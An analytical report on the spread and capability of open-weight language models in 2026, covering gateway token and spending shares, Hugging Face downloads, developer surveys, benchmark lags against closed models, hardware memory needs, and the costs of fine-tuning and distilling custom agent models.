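Open-weight models processed 56% of Vercel's tokens in August but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending. Closed models processed the other 44% and accounted for 86% of spending. On average, an open-weight token therefore cost about an eighth as much as a closed one, since (14/56) ÷ (86/44) is about 0.13. Vaughan-Nichols calculated the inverse, finding that a closed token cost 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one.

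The table shows the same calculation for the two earlier months. The June figures come from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of an open-weight token, relative to a closed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | about a tenth or less |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | about a sixth |
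| August | 56% | 14% | about an eighth |

The first of two reasons for the gap between tokens and spending is that customers send different work to different models. DeepSeek's cheapest model, V4 Flash, processed nearly a fifth of all the gateway's tokens in July at a sixteenth of the average price. Anthropic has nothing that cheap, and took 65% of spending on 30% of tokens. Even within coding, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, while Anthropic took more than 80% of the spending. Vercel's explanation is that buyers first decide how good a model the task needs, then look for the lowest price.

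Until July, the open-weight developers had little to sell at higher prices. Then Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 won significant business at more than eleven times DeepSeek's price per token, and the two companies accounted for more than 90% of that month's growth in the open-weight share of spending. Both models are built for long agent tasks. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as Moonshot's earlier K2.5.

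The ratio doesn't show that the same job costs an eighth as much on an open model, because it compares averages over different work and some models use far more tokens than others to reach the same answer. Price per task is a fairer comparison. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn report, gives these prices for a software engineering test on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did about equally well. GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task on average, a little under a third of Fable 5's $13.41. Vercel also values every request at the developer's list price, so its estimates leave out any discounts that large customers negotiate.

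Token share is the better guide to the spread of capability, because a cheap model can do a task as well as an expensive one if the task is within its reach. Share of spending matters more for whether developers can keep paying for new models, and 14% is not much to divide among them. On August 16 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla records as the first rise in an open model's list price. DeepSeek may have been short of computing capacity, or may have been charging too little to continue.

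### What Hugging Face's downloads count

Routing services have data only on models that someone other than the user is running. Hugging Face records an earlier step, the download of a model's weights by a person or a program. By the summer it held 2.96 million public model repositories (folders with a model's files), according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* (2026), which repeats figures from Hugging Face's summer report. Of the models, 85.6% had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

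These figures show that most of the millions of models have had hardly any users, so the number of models is not evidence that they have spread widely. The count is also becoming a worse measure of human activity. According to 凤凰网, software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the site in September.

The concentration of downloads is a much weaker guide to how many people use open models. If everyone on Earth downloaded the same model, downloads would be completely concentrated even though everyone had the capability. Most Linux users likewise choose from a few of its hundreds of distributions. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) analysed 348,181 models on Hugging Face and found that 1% of them, about 3,500, had 99% of downloads. Two years later, nearly all downloads go to a similar proportion, 1.5% of 2.96 million repositories, but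 that is about 44,000 repositories, roughly twelve times as many.

Downloads are concentrated in a small share of models, which limits how many developers' decisions matter. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, received 49.6% of downloads. The Open Source Initiative argues that this concentration makes a developer's undisclosed choices matter more. It could also help oversight, since outsiders who want to test the models people use can start with a fairly short list.

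The download figures are less precise than their decimal places suggest. In March, Hugging Face reported that about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads, but the summer figure was 85.6%. The two reports must have counted differently, because new models can't explain the difference. The number of repositories grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million over the first seven months of the year, and even if none of the new ones had reached 200 downloads, the share would have risen only to about 59%.

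Download totals vary even more. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers the 3,000 most downloaded models on July 9, 2026. The top model had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the sample, which puts the sample's total at about 2.8 billion. Hugging Face normally displays downloads for the past 30 days. If the snapshot uses that figure, these models had more downloads in a month than Longpre and colleagues counted in five years, a difference that growth alone can hardly explain.

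Download counts record how often a model's files are retrieved, not how many people use it. A company whose servers fetch a model every time they restart adds a download each time, while someone who downloads it once and copies it to ten laptops adds only one. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate its counts, especially for small models. The problem has no obvious solution, and even *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open-model adoption, takes its main data from Hugging Face.

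Among repositories that state a parameter count, models with fewer than one billion parameters take 83% of all downloads, and models above 100 billion take about 1%. These figures do not show that people run small models at home, because most of the small models cannot act as agents or even hold a conversation. The most downloaded, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that a search program can find other sentences with a similar meaning. Small models of this kind are parts inside other software, much as Linux is. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had about 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026. Thirteen of the year's 25 most downloaded models date from 2022, and none from 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on the summer report.

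That leaves about 16% of downloads for models between one billion and 100 billion parameters, a range that includes the models Nvidia recommends for local agents. In August, Meta and Nvidia each released a model of about 30 billion parameters intended for agents on local hardware. 凤凰网 reports that by the end of November people and programs had downloaded Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 2.44 million times and Meta's Muse Glimmer 1.25 million times. All-MiniLM-L6-v2 receives 2.44 million downloads in about eight hours.

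The largest models have more users than the 1% figure suggests. There are fewer of these models, and most are recent. Hugging Face cites a calculation by the project behind *The ATOM Report* that compares the ten most popular models in each size class. The median model with 1 to 9 billion parameters had only about four times as many downloads as the median model above 100 billion. A hosting company also needs to download a model only once to serve it to thousands of customers. Kimi K3 ranked eighth by tokens on Vercel's gateway on the last full day of July, and nearly all of the people behind that traffic will never have downloaded its weights.

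Scientists are one identifiable group of users. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones, according to 凤凰网. This is unsurprising because researchers need the weights to look inside a model or to repeat an experiment a year later on exactly the same version.

### What developers report

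The best survey evidence comes from Mozilla and SlashData, a firm that studies software developers. They surveyed 1,494 people who were adding AI features to applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. Adoption of open models was highest in Greater China and the rest of East Asia, at 89% in each.

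Of the developers who used open models, 51% ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla emphasises this 12-point gap, but the gap is smaller as a share of all respondents because more developers use open models to begin with. Multiplying adoption rates by production rates gives about 40% of all respondents with an open model in production and about 45% with a closed one.

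Mozilla's results include a table, based on 1,411 responses, of the difficulties developers have with open models:

| Difficulty | Share of developers naming it |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance concerns | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
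| Difficulty of fine-tuning or customising | 18% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major difficulties | 12% |

Mozilla also found that cost and privacy are developers' top reasons for choosing a model. This can be consistent with the first two rows, because the weights are free but users still pay for hardware, and a company that keeps its data away from an outside provider has to secure the server itself. Security worries also vary by region, from 18% in Greater China to 39% in South Asia.

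SlashData concludes that the obstacle is the work of running a model, and that quality matters little. The table supports this only moderately. Performance ranks near the bottom of the difficulties, but it is only ten percentage points below the top one, and no difficulty affects much more than a quarter of developers. A comparison of 1,410 developers who had kept or abandoned open models is better evidence. Both groups named cost and compliance about equally often, but those who had abandoned open models were more likely to name operational problems.

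Among 954 professional developers, the production rate for closed models rose with company size, from 54% at businesses with 2 to 50 employees to 73% at those with more than 1,000. The rate for open models stayed between 53% and 57% at every size. SlashData reasons that large companies would have overcome a lack of money or expertise, so open models must need better tools. That may be right, but another explanation also fits the higher rate for closed models at large companies. These companies care about security certificates and contracts with a supplier they can hold responsible, which better tools for open models would not supply. Mozilla notes that closed providers include such certificates by default.

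SlashData's survey covers developers who build AI into applications, so it misses people who install OpenClaw to sort their mail. Its results also do not separate developers who run the weights themselves, for example on their own graphics card, from those who pay a company to do it, for example by calling DeepSeek's service. The complaints about hardware and maintenance suggest that many respondents do run their own models, though possibly on rented servers.

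### Running models locally

All of the OpenRouter and Vercel traffic ran through other people's servers. Much of it may have gone to the models' own developers, because Vercel describes the four companies in its open-weight count as "serving their own models at scale". In that case, the developer has as much control as with a closed model, and the gateway is a second point of control. Vercel knows enough about its traffic to sort it into coding, personal assistants and back-office work. So most of the growth in open-weight tokens is in use that companies can still see and stop.

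Models running on their users' own hardware don't send tokens through a gateway, so gateway statistics miss their use. The closest public measure is downloads of files in GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads. These files usually hold quantized weights, which use fewer bits per number so that the model fits in less memory. People choose GGUF mainly to run models on ordinary computers. GGUF versions of Qwen models receive about 39.6 million downloads a month, nearly twice as many as Gemma's and more than five times as many as Llama's, according to 华尔街见闻.

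Download counts are hard to convert into a number of people, because one person may try several versions of a model in an evening and automated systems also fetch GGUF files. If 90% of the Qwen downloads were repeats or automated, about four million a month would remain, and if 99% were, about 400,000 would. Nobody has published the true proportion. The count also leaves out models that people get elsewhere, such as from Ollama's own library.

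The supply of such files has grown. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote in May that the site had 176,000 public GGUF models, and that about 9,200 new ones had appeared in each of March and April, up from 5,100 a month over the winter. The summer report gives a much higher growth figure, 464% in seven months, for repositories that declare the format. By Delangue's numbers, the total grew by only about a fifth between January and the end of April, so most of the 464% probably comes from changes in how people label their files.

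Volunteers make most of these conversions. Of 28,531 GGUF versions of Qwen models, Alibaba's Qwen team published 54, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news site's account of the summer report. So most people who run Qwen at home are probably using a file that the Qwen team neither made nor checked.

There appears to be no direct estimate of how many people run language models locally, or of how many run agents that way. There is also no reliable count of OpenClaw installations. The claim of "millions" in early 2026 came without a method, and an installation would not show which model the agent calls. DeepSeek's count of its own framework's users does not help either, because it covers only its official service. A survey could narrow this down by asking agent users where the model runs.

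## Benchmarks: what an agent can do on hardware you own

Benchmarks give a fair idea of what an agent on a home computer could do, though no one has counted how many such agents are running. The best open-weight models are about three to six months behind the best publicly available closed models, but these open models are much too large for a home computer. An agent that runs entirely on its owner's computer is further behind, perhaps by about a year.

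### The lag in months, and in hours of work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. On that index, the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. Epoch measured each day's lag from the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. A previous calculation, for January 2023 to October 2025, gave three months.

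The result depends heavily on how Epoch defined "significantly". Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably worse can pass that test. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

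*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure. It uses the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, which puts old and new models on one continuous scale. On December 3 the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The 93-day lag is short compared with Epoch's figure under its stricter rule, which resembles Raschka's, but Raschka's figure describes a single day and Epoch's is an average over five months.

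The lag on any single day can mislead, because it grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Lags on release day have also varied a lot. They were 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 95 for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

For some skills the lag is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is the best open model. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

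A lag is easier to picture as hours of work. The evaluation group METR measures models' time horizons. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and found that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed models, whose horizons doubled every 5.5 months. At that rate, closed models' horizons grow by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, in 4.4 months. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open model of the same date would have had a horizon of about seven hours.

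The formula uses the closed models' doubling time because the lag measures how long ago closed models matched today's open ones. Mozilla's doubling time for open models was shorter, at 3.9 months. If closed models also doubled every 3.9 months, the same 4.4-month lag would put open models behind by a factor of 2^(4.4/3.9), or about 2.2, and the open model's horizon would be five and a half hours instead of seven. Open models can therefore fall further behind in the work they can do while the lag in months stays the same.

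Open models would catch up in about eleven months if both of Mozilla's rates continued, but that seems too optimistic. Mozilla describes its fit as a simplified reproduction, and Epoch's estimate of the lag has grown slightly since last year.

### Whether the gap has widened since September

The best-known single score is Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results on several tests. On September 1, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model, according to Mozilla. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a 65. The best open-weight model on what appears to be the same version of the index is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 in late October. If that score still stands, the gap is now about 19 points.

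Roughly half of that increase came from a change of tests. On October 23, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had scored 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Four days later, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of the index, with harder tests. Neither model had changed, but Kimi dropped to 46 while Opus 5.5 still scored 58.

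Earlier revisions had similar effects. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded a score of 51 for GLM-5.2, nine points below the leading closed model. On a later version, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GLM-5.2* gives the same model 34, nineteen points below Fable 5.1. Scores from different versions are not comparable. A three-point gap on an easy test may also reflect a much larger difference in ability.

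The rest of the increase, from 12 points to 19, came from the release of Fable 5.2. Moonshot or another developer may narrow the gap with its next model, as has happened after earlier releases of closed models. The gap in time has hardly changed, from 95 days for Kimi K3 at its release to 93 days for K3.1 Pro now.

### Where open models match closed ones

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. The table compares the best open-weight score with a leading closed one. The DeepSWE and FMR-Bench rows come from Amazon (2026), the FrontierSWE row from *Amazon Ergo vs. Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026), and most of the others from Artificial Analysis.

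| Work | Test | Best open-weight model | Leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in a computer terminal | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 67% | All lower |
| Software repair | DeepSWE | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 77.9% | Opus 5.5, 71.3% |
| Office chores across several apps | AutomationBench-AA | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 73.3% | Gemini 4 Argon, 78% |
| Code changes a project would accept | FrontierCode 2.0 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 28% | Opus 5.5, 46% |
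| Harder software engineering | FrontierSWE v2 | Ergo, 31.5% | Opus 5.5, 62.3% |
| Scientific research in a terminal | Terminal-Bench-Science | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 34% | GPT-6 Astra, 63% |
| Difficult academic questions | HLE-Diamond | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 37% | Opus 5.5, 68% |
| Amazon's own business tasks | FMR-Bench | Ergo, 65.4% | Opus 5.5, 85.3% |

Open models do best at terminal work. Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol. K3.1 Pro now leads every closed model that Artificial Analysis tested on the current version.

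AutomationBench-AA is probably the closest of these tests to what people ask of OpenClaw. It has 657 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Sheets and similar services. An agent scores zero on a task if it breaks a guardrail, meaning something that was in order at the start and should have stayed that way. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both score slightly higher than Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. So the best open models are about as good as most of the best closed ones at sorting mail and updating spreadsheets.

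On software repair, Kimi beats Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but no open model scores above 28% on FrontierCode, where Opus 5.5 gets 46%. FrontierCode tests whether a project's maintainer would merge a change, and a change that works can still fail that review. DeepSWE may also be too easy to separate the strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 69.2% on it and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scores 71.2%, but the two are 25 points apart on Amazon's business tasks. A tie on DeepSWE is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good at harder work.

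GLM-5.3 shows the same pattern more strongly. In Amazon's comparison it scores 69.5% on DeepSWE, almost level with Opus 5.5, but 44.3% on Amazon's business tasks and 5.7% on Terminal-Bench-Science. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, also did well in engineering. In July it scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' engineering index, two points behind Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder.

Closed models are still better at expert office work. On GDPval-AA v2, which compares reports, spreadsheets and other professional documents in pairs, Claude Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of Kimi K3. A lead of that size means that the judges would prefer Fable's work in about 63% of comparisons and K3's in the other 37%.

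The difference was much larger for very long documents. In a test with several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek V4-Pro found 41%, according to Mozilla. Both models are now several months old. An agent would need this ability to read a year of someone's email, but a home computer seldom has enough memory for that much text.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's business grow so fast, whereas nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work. Benchmarks support the claim about Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 for routine tasks, but they also show that few open models are near the top. In October, before Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, the best downloadable models scored 32 on the Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's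 small, cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36.

### What fits in memory

Most of these open models would not fit on a home computer. A model's weights need to be in memory while it runs, and the space they take is easy to estimate:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Quantized to 4 bits, it needs about 14 GB and fits on a home graphics card. A model with 750 billion parameters needs about 375 GB even at 4 bits.

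Real file sizes are close to this estimate. DeepSeek's V4 Flash has 304 billion parameters, so the formula gives 152 GB at 4 bits. The files on Hugging Face take up 167 GB, as Willison noted, which is 4.4 bits per parameter. Developers often keep some parts of a model at higher precision, which would explain the difference.

| Hardware | Memory | Example | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop or small graphics card | 12 to 16 GB | Models of 9 to 12 billion parameters | 5 to 6 GB |
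| Large home graphics card | 24 GB | Qwen, 27 billion | About 14 GB |
| One data-centre card (Nvidia H100) | 80 GB | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, about 120 billion | About 60 GB |
| One server with eight H100s | 640 GB | Amazon's Ergo, 1.1 trillion | About 550 GB |
| More than one such server | Over 640 GB | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | About 1,400 GB |

The 27-billion-parameter model leaves about 10 GB of a 24 GB card free for the agent's context, and a long task can fill that.

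Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. One of Alibaba's Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion per token. This makes the model faster but doesn't reduce the memory it needs, since any parameter may be used for the next token. At 4 bits per parameter, this Qwen3 model takes up about 118 GB.

Hardware requirements also vary by a model's country of origin. In five of the first seven months of 2026, the largest American open release had fewer than 130 billion parameters, according to theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026*. At 4 bits, a model of that size fits on one H100. The largest Chinese releases ranged from about 754 billion to 2.78 trillion parameters and need at least a server. An individual would therefore have to rent hardware to run most of the open models that come closest to the closed ones.

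Mozilla estimated in September that the best model that ran on one server scored ten points below the top of the Intelligence Index, and the best that ran on one GPU scored 23 points below. The gap for a single GPU is presumably larger on the harder tests of version 5.

Models that run on home hardware may be about a year behind the best closed models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched what the best closed models could do a year or less earlier. If that still holds, a good home agent in December 2026 is roughly as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. Epoch's finding is more than a year old and concerns general benchmarks, so it may overstate how well small models do on long agent tasks. But small models have improved quickly. In August 2026 Willison called Qwen 3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model" after comparing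 its size with open models of 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters.

A laptop running a model of 9 to 12 billion parameters will do worse than this and can probably handle only short jobs with a few tool calls.

Quantization makes a model perform worse, and most published scores leave this loss out. In August, Artificial Analysis began rerunning three tests on copies of gpt-oss-120b at different hosting companies and reporting each result as a percentage of a reference copy's score. Some of the losses come from quantization and others from the host's settings. Home users who download a volunteer's 4-bit version face the same risk, and usually nobody measures it.

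Running a large model privately is also hard to justify on cost alone. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives an average cost of $2.11 per test task on Moonshot's own service. At that price, each $10,000 of hardware has to run about 4,700 tasks to pay for itself, not counting electricity. Gupta (2026), in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, also concludes that Ergo costs more to self-host, and that businesses accept this to keep their data in house. Amazon also tuned Ergo for its own chips, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), so it may not be easy to run on other chips at first.

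### How much of a score belongs to the framework

A benchmark for agents always tests a model together with some framework. To compare models fairly, Artificial Analysis runs several of its tests in its own framework, Stirrup. In its test of office projects, for instance, every model gets the same instructions, a tool for running code, and up to 500 turns. Differences in the scores come mainly from the models. But few people use Stirrup for their own work, and the same model may do better or worse in OpenClaw.

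Running one model in several frameworks on the same tasks would measure the framework's effect directly. Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, which uses DeepSWE and two other tests, only partly does this. It scores complete coding agents, so a high score may be due as much to the framework as to the model.

Amazon and Artificial Analysis ran Terminal-Bench-Science separately. Amazon got 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 61.2% for Opus 5.5 and 35.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis got 63%, 59% and 34%. The framework, the settings and chance together changed the scores by two to five points, far less than the gap of about 30 between Kimi and Astra. This indirect evidence counts somewhat against Grootendorst's view that the framework may matter as much as the model. It doesn't refute that view, because both companies presumably used competent frameworks, and a bad one could lower scores much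 more.

Reasoning settings can matter more than either. Opus 5.5 scores 58 on the Intelligence Index at maximum reasoning effort and 35 at low effort, which costs about a tenth as much. The low-effort score is well below Kimi K3.1 Pro's 46. Open models face the same trade-off, which is harsher on home hardware. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens during the index's tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. A home machine that generates tokens slowly may take all night over a job that a data centre finishes in minutes, so its owner has a strong reason to choose low effort.

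Software around a closed model can also lower its score. When a safety filter flagged a request to Claude Fable 5, the service refused it, or passed it to the older Opus 4.8 if the tester had allowed this. Artificial Analysis saw requests passed to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of its tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Fable 5's results therefore understate what its weights could do, and open-weight models probably lag further behind the closed developers' underlying capability than the published figures show. For ordinary customers, the score with the filter is the one that matters.

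### Where the scores may mislead

Model developers run many of the tests themselves. Mozilla notes that most of the Kimi K3 results it lists come from vendors. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, nobody outside the company could check the numbers against the weights. Moonshot's figures put the model about level with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' old index gave a broadly similar result, but its new index did not. Moonshot apparently reported its results accurately enough, but on tests that suited its model.

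Amazon also had an interest in its results. It designed FMR-Bench, on which Ergo ranks first among open models. But Ergo scores 20 points below Opus 5.5 on the same test, and that gap is more believable because Amazon had no reason to exaggerate it.

Contamination is another possible reason for high scores. If a test's questions are public, a developer may train on them, deliberately or by accident, or tune the model until it does well on that kind of question. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and suspects that their developers tune more aggressively for public tests. Amazon kept its business tasks out of training, and the gap between open-weight and closed models is indeed much larger on those tasks than on DeepSWE.

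Contamination explains only part of the new 12-point gap between Kimi and Opus 5.5. About seven of those points come from the two tests on which Kimi does worst, HLE-Diamond (10% of the Intelligence Index) and Terminal-Bench-Science (15%). Both tests are public, although private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index. Kimi's low scores on these two tests more likely reflect a real lack of knowledge and scientific skill.

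Real users rank the models differently again. Ergo scores higher than Opus 5.5 on DeepSWE, but in early December it ranked only 32nd on the Agent Arena Index and fourth among open models, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026).

Reliability is the hardest thing to judge from these numbers. A time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, yet Mozilla writes that for tasks under eight hours "either model does the job". Most benchmark scores are also averages over attempts. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts has only about a 33% chance (0.8^5) of getting the same job right five times in a row. Artificial Analysis has a data analysis test that gives credit only when all five attempts succeed, but leaves it out of its main index.

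The test conditions are also easier than real use in some ways. In the office-project test, the agent has no internet connection and starts each task from prepared files, so an error in one week's work can't affect the next. An OpenClaw agent keeps its own notes for months, and its earlier mistakes carry over into later work. It also reads a mailbox that any stranger can write to.

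## Training experiments: how hard it is to make a custom model

Further training can make a model good at one organisation's work even if the model is mediocre overall. In experiments published in 2026, the computing needed to train a 32-billion-parameter coding model this way cost a few thousand dollars. The cost was this low because other organisations had already paid to train the base model and, in the cheapest cases, a stronger model for it to learn from.

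### The steps from base model to agent

A company that wants an agent to answer its helpdesk tickets first chooses a base model that fits its hardware, has an acceptable licence and can already produce valid tool calls. A model that often gets the format of these calls wrong can't work as an agent, even if it is otherwise capable. *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026), a project of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), used Alibaba's Qwen 3-32B instead of the earlier Qwen 2.5 because Qwen 3 was better at tool calls.

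Next, the company collects trajectories, which are records of every instruction, tool call and result in a finished task. Some may come from its own staff, but a stronger model usually produces them. The company then fine-tunes the base model on these records, adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token the recorded agent produced. After a few passes through the records, the model imitates the recorded agent's behavior.

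Imitation gives the model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, so the company also builds practice environments. One might be a copy of the ticket system filled with invented customers, with a script that checks whether the agent closed the right ticket and sent the right reply. Building these by hand is slow. Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *OpenForgeRL*, automated most of the work with AI agents. The agents propose tasks, discard duplicates, and build each environment and its scoring script. They then have another model attempt the task, and they repair whatever is broken.

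The next stage is reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues used a common algorithm called GRPO, in which the model attempts the same task several times and each attempt's score is compared with the group's average. Suppose three of eight attempts succeed and score 1, and the other five fail and score 0. The average is 0.375, so each success counts as +0.625 and each failure as −0.375 (most versions also rescale these numbers). Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. Fine-tuning therefore normally comes first, so that the model succeeds at least some of the time.

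The company should test the resulting model more than once, on tasks that it kept out of training. Shen and colleagues tested each setup three times, and the scores typically varied by about 1.2 percentage points from run to run. The improvements claimed for new coding-agent methods are often only one to three points, so a company that tests once could easily mistake random variation for improvement.

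A model can lose some of its gains when it is deployed in a different framework from the one it was trained in. Ai2 trained its model in the SWE-agent framework. In Anthropic's Claude Code, which names its tools differently, the model tried to call a "submit" tool that doesn't exist, and small differences in formatting could send it into a loop of checking edits it had already made. Ai2 wrote a program to translate between the two. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by training the model inside the framework it will use. Their software records each request and reply that passes between the framework and the model, so OpenClaw can run as usual while the training program receives the data it needs.

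### Low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning need not change every weight. A layer of a language model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves W as it is and learns a correction to it, built from two much thinner matrices:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The developer chooses the rank, r, and α is a constant that scales the correction.

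A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 adapter for that layer has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 weights, or about 0.8% as many.

Training an adapter instead of the full model mainly reduces memory use. Full fine-tuning with standard software takes roughly 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores each weight, its gradient and some running averages. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 512 GB. With an adapter, the frozen weights take 64 GB at 16 bits or 16 GB at 4 bits, and the program stores gradients and running averages only for the adapter's small matrices. Long trajectories need more memory, but the job can fit on one data-centre card instead of a server full of them.

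A rank-16 correction is less flexible than full fine-tuning because it can change a layer in only 16 independent directions. That is often enough to teach a model a format or a narrow kind of task, but less likely to be enough for a large body of new knowledge. Ai2 had the hardware for full fine-tuning and chose that method.

### Distillation: what SERA cost and achieved

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. SERA consists almost entirely of distillation. Its teachers were two of Z.ai's open-weight models, GLM-4.5-Air and the larger GLM-4.6.

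The difficulty with distilling a coding agent is finding enough tasks with known answers. Earlier projects inserted bugs into working programs and ran the programs' tests to see whether the teacher model had fixed them, which works only for software with good tests. Shen and colleagues instead picked a function at random and told the teacher, vaguely, that it had a certain type of bug. The teacher looked through the code and made a change, often just tidying, then wrote a description of it. In a second attempt, it tried to reproduce the change from that description alone. The score was the share of the first attempt's changed lines that reappeared in the second.

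Student models trained on trajectories that reproduced none of the original change did as well as those trained on perfect matches, at least up to 7,400 examples. For now, this removes the most laborious step. Shen and colleagues suggest that a student model at this stage is learning to navigate a program and turn a request into an edit, which even a wrong answer can demonstrate. They expect correctness to matter more for stronger models.

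Student models performed much better when their training data included the teacher's reasoning. Students trained on full trajectories from GLM-4.5-Air solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real bug reports. Those trained on the tool calls alone solved 23%, slightly fewer than Qwen 3-32B solved before this training. Companies that sell closed models often hide the full reasoning, and many forbid customers from using the models' outputs to train competing models, so open-weight models are more convenient teachers.

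The table shows Qwen 3-32B's scores after training on increasing amounts of data from GLM-4.5-Air. The costs cover generating the data and training the model, assuming the team runs GLM-4.5-Air itself.

| Training examples | Cost | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.4% |
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 3,000 | $560 | 39.7% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

The first $75 of spending raised the model's score by nine points, but the last $1,600 added fewer than three. Shen and colleagues fitted the curve score = c − a × cost^(−b), where c is the score the model would approach with unlimited spending. They estimate c at about 70%, but caution that this goes far beyond their data. On this curve, reaching 50% would cost about $15,000, or $7,000 if the team paid for the teacher model through Z.ai's service.

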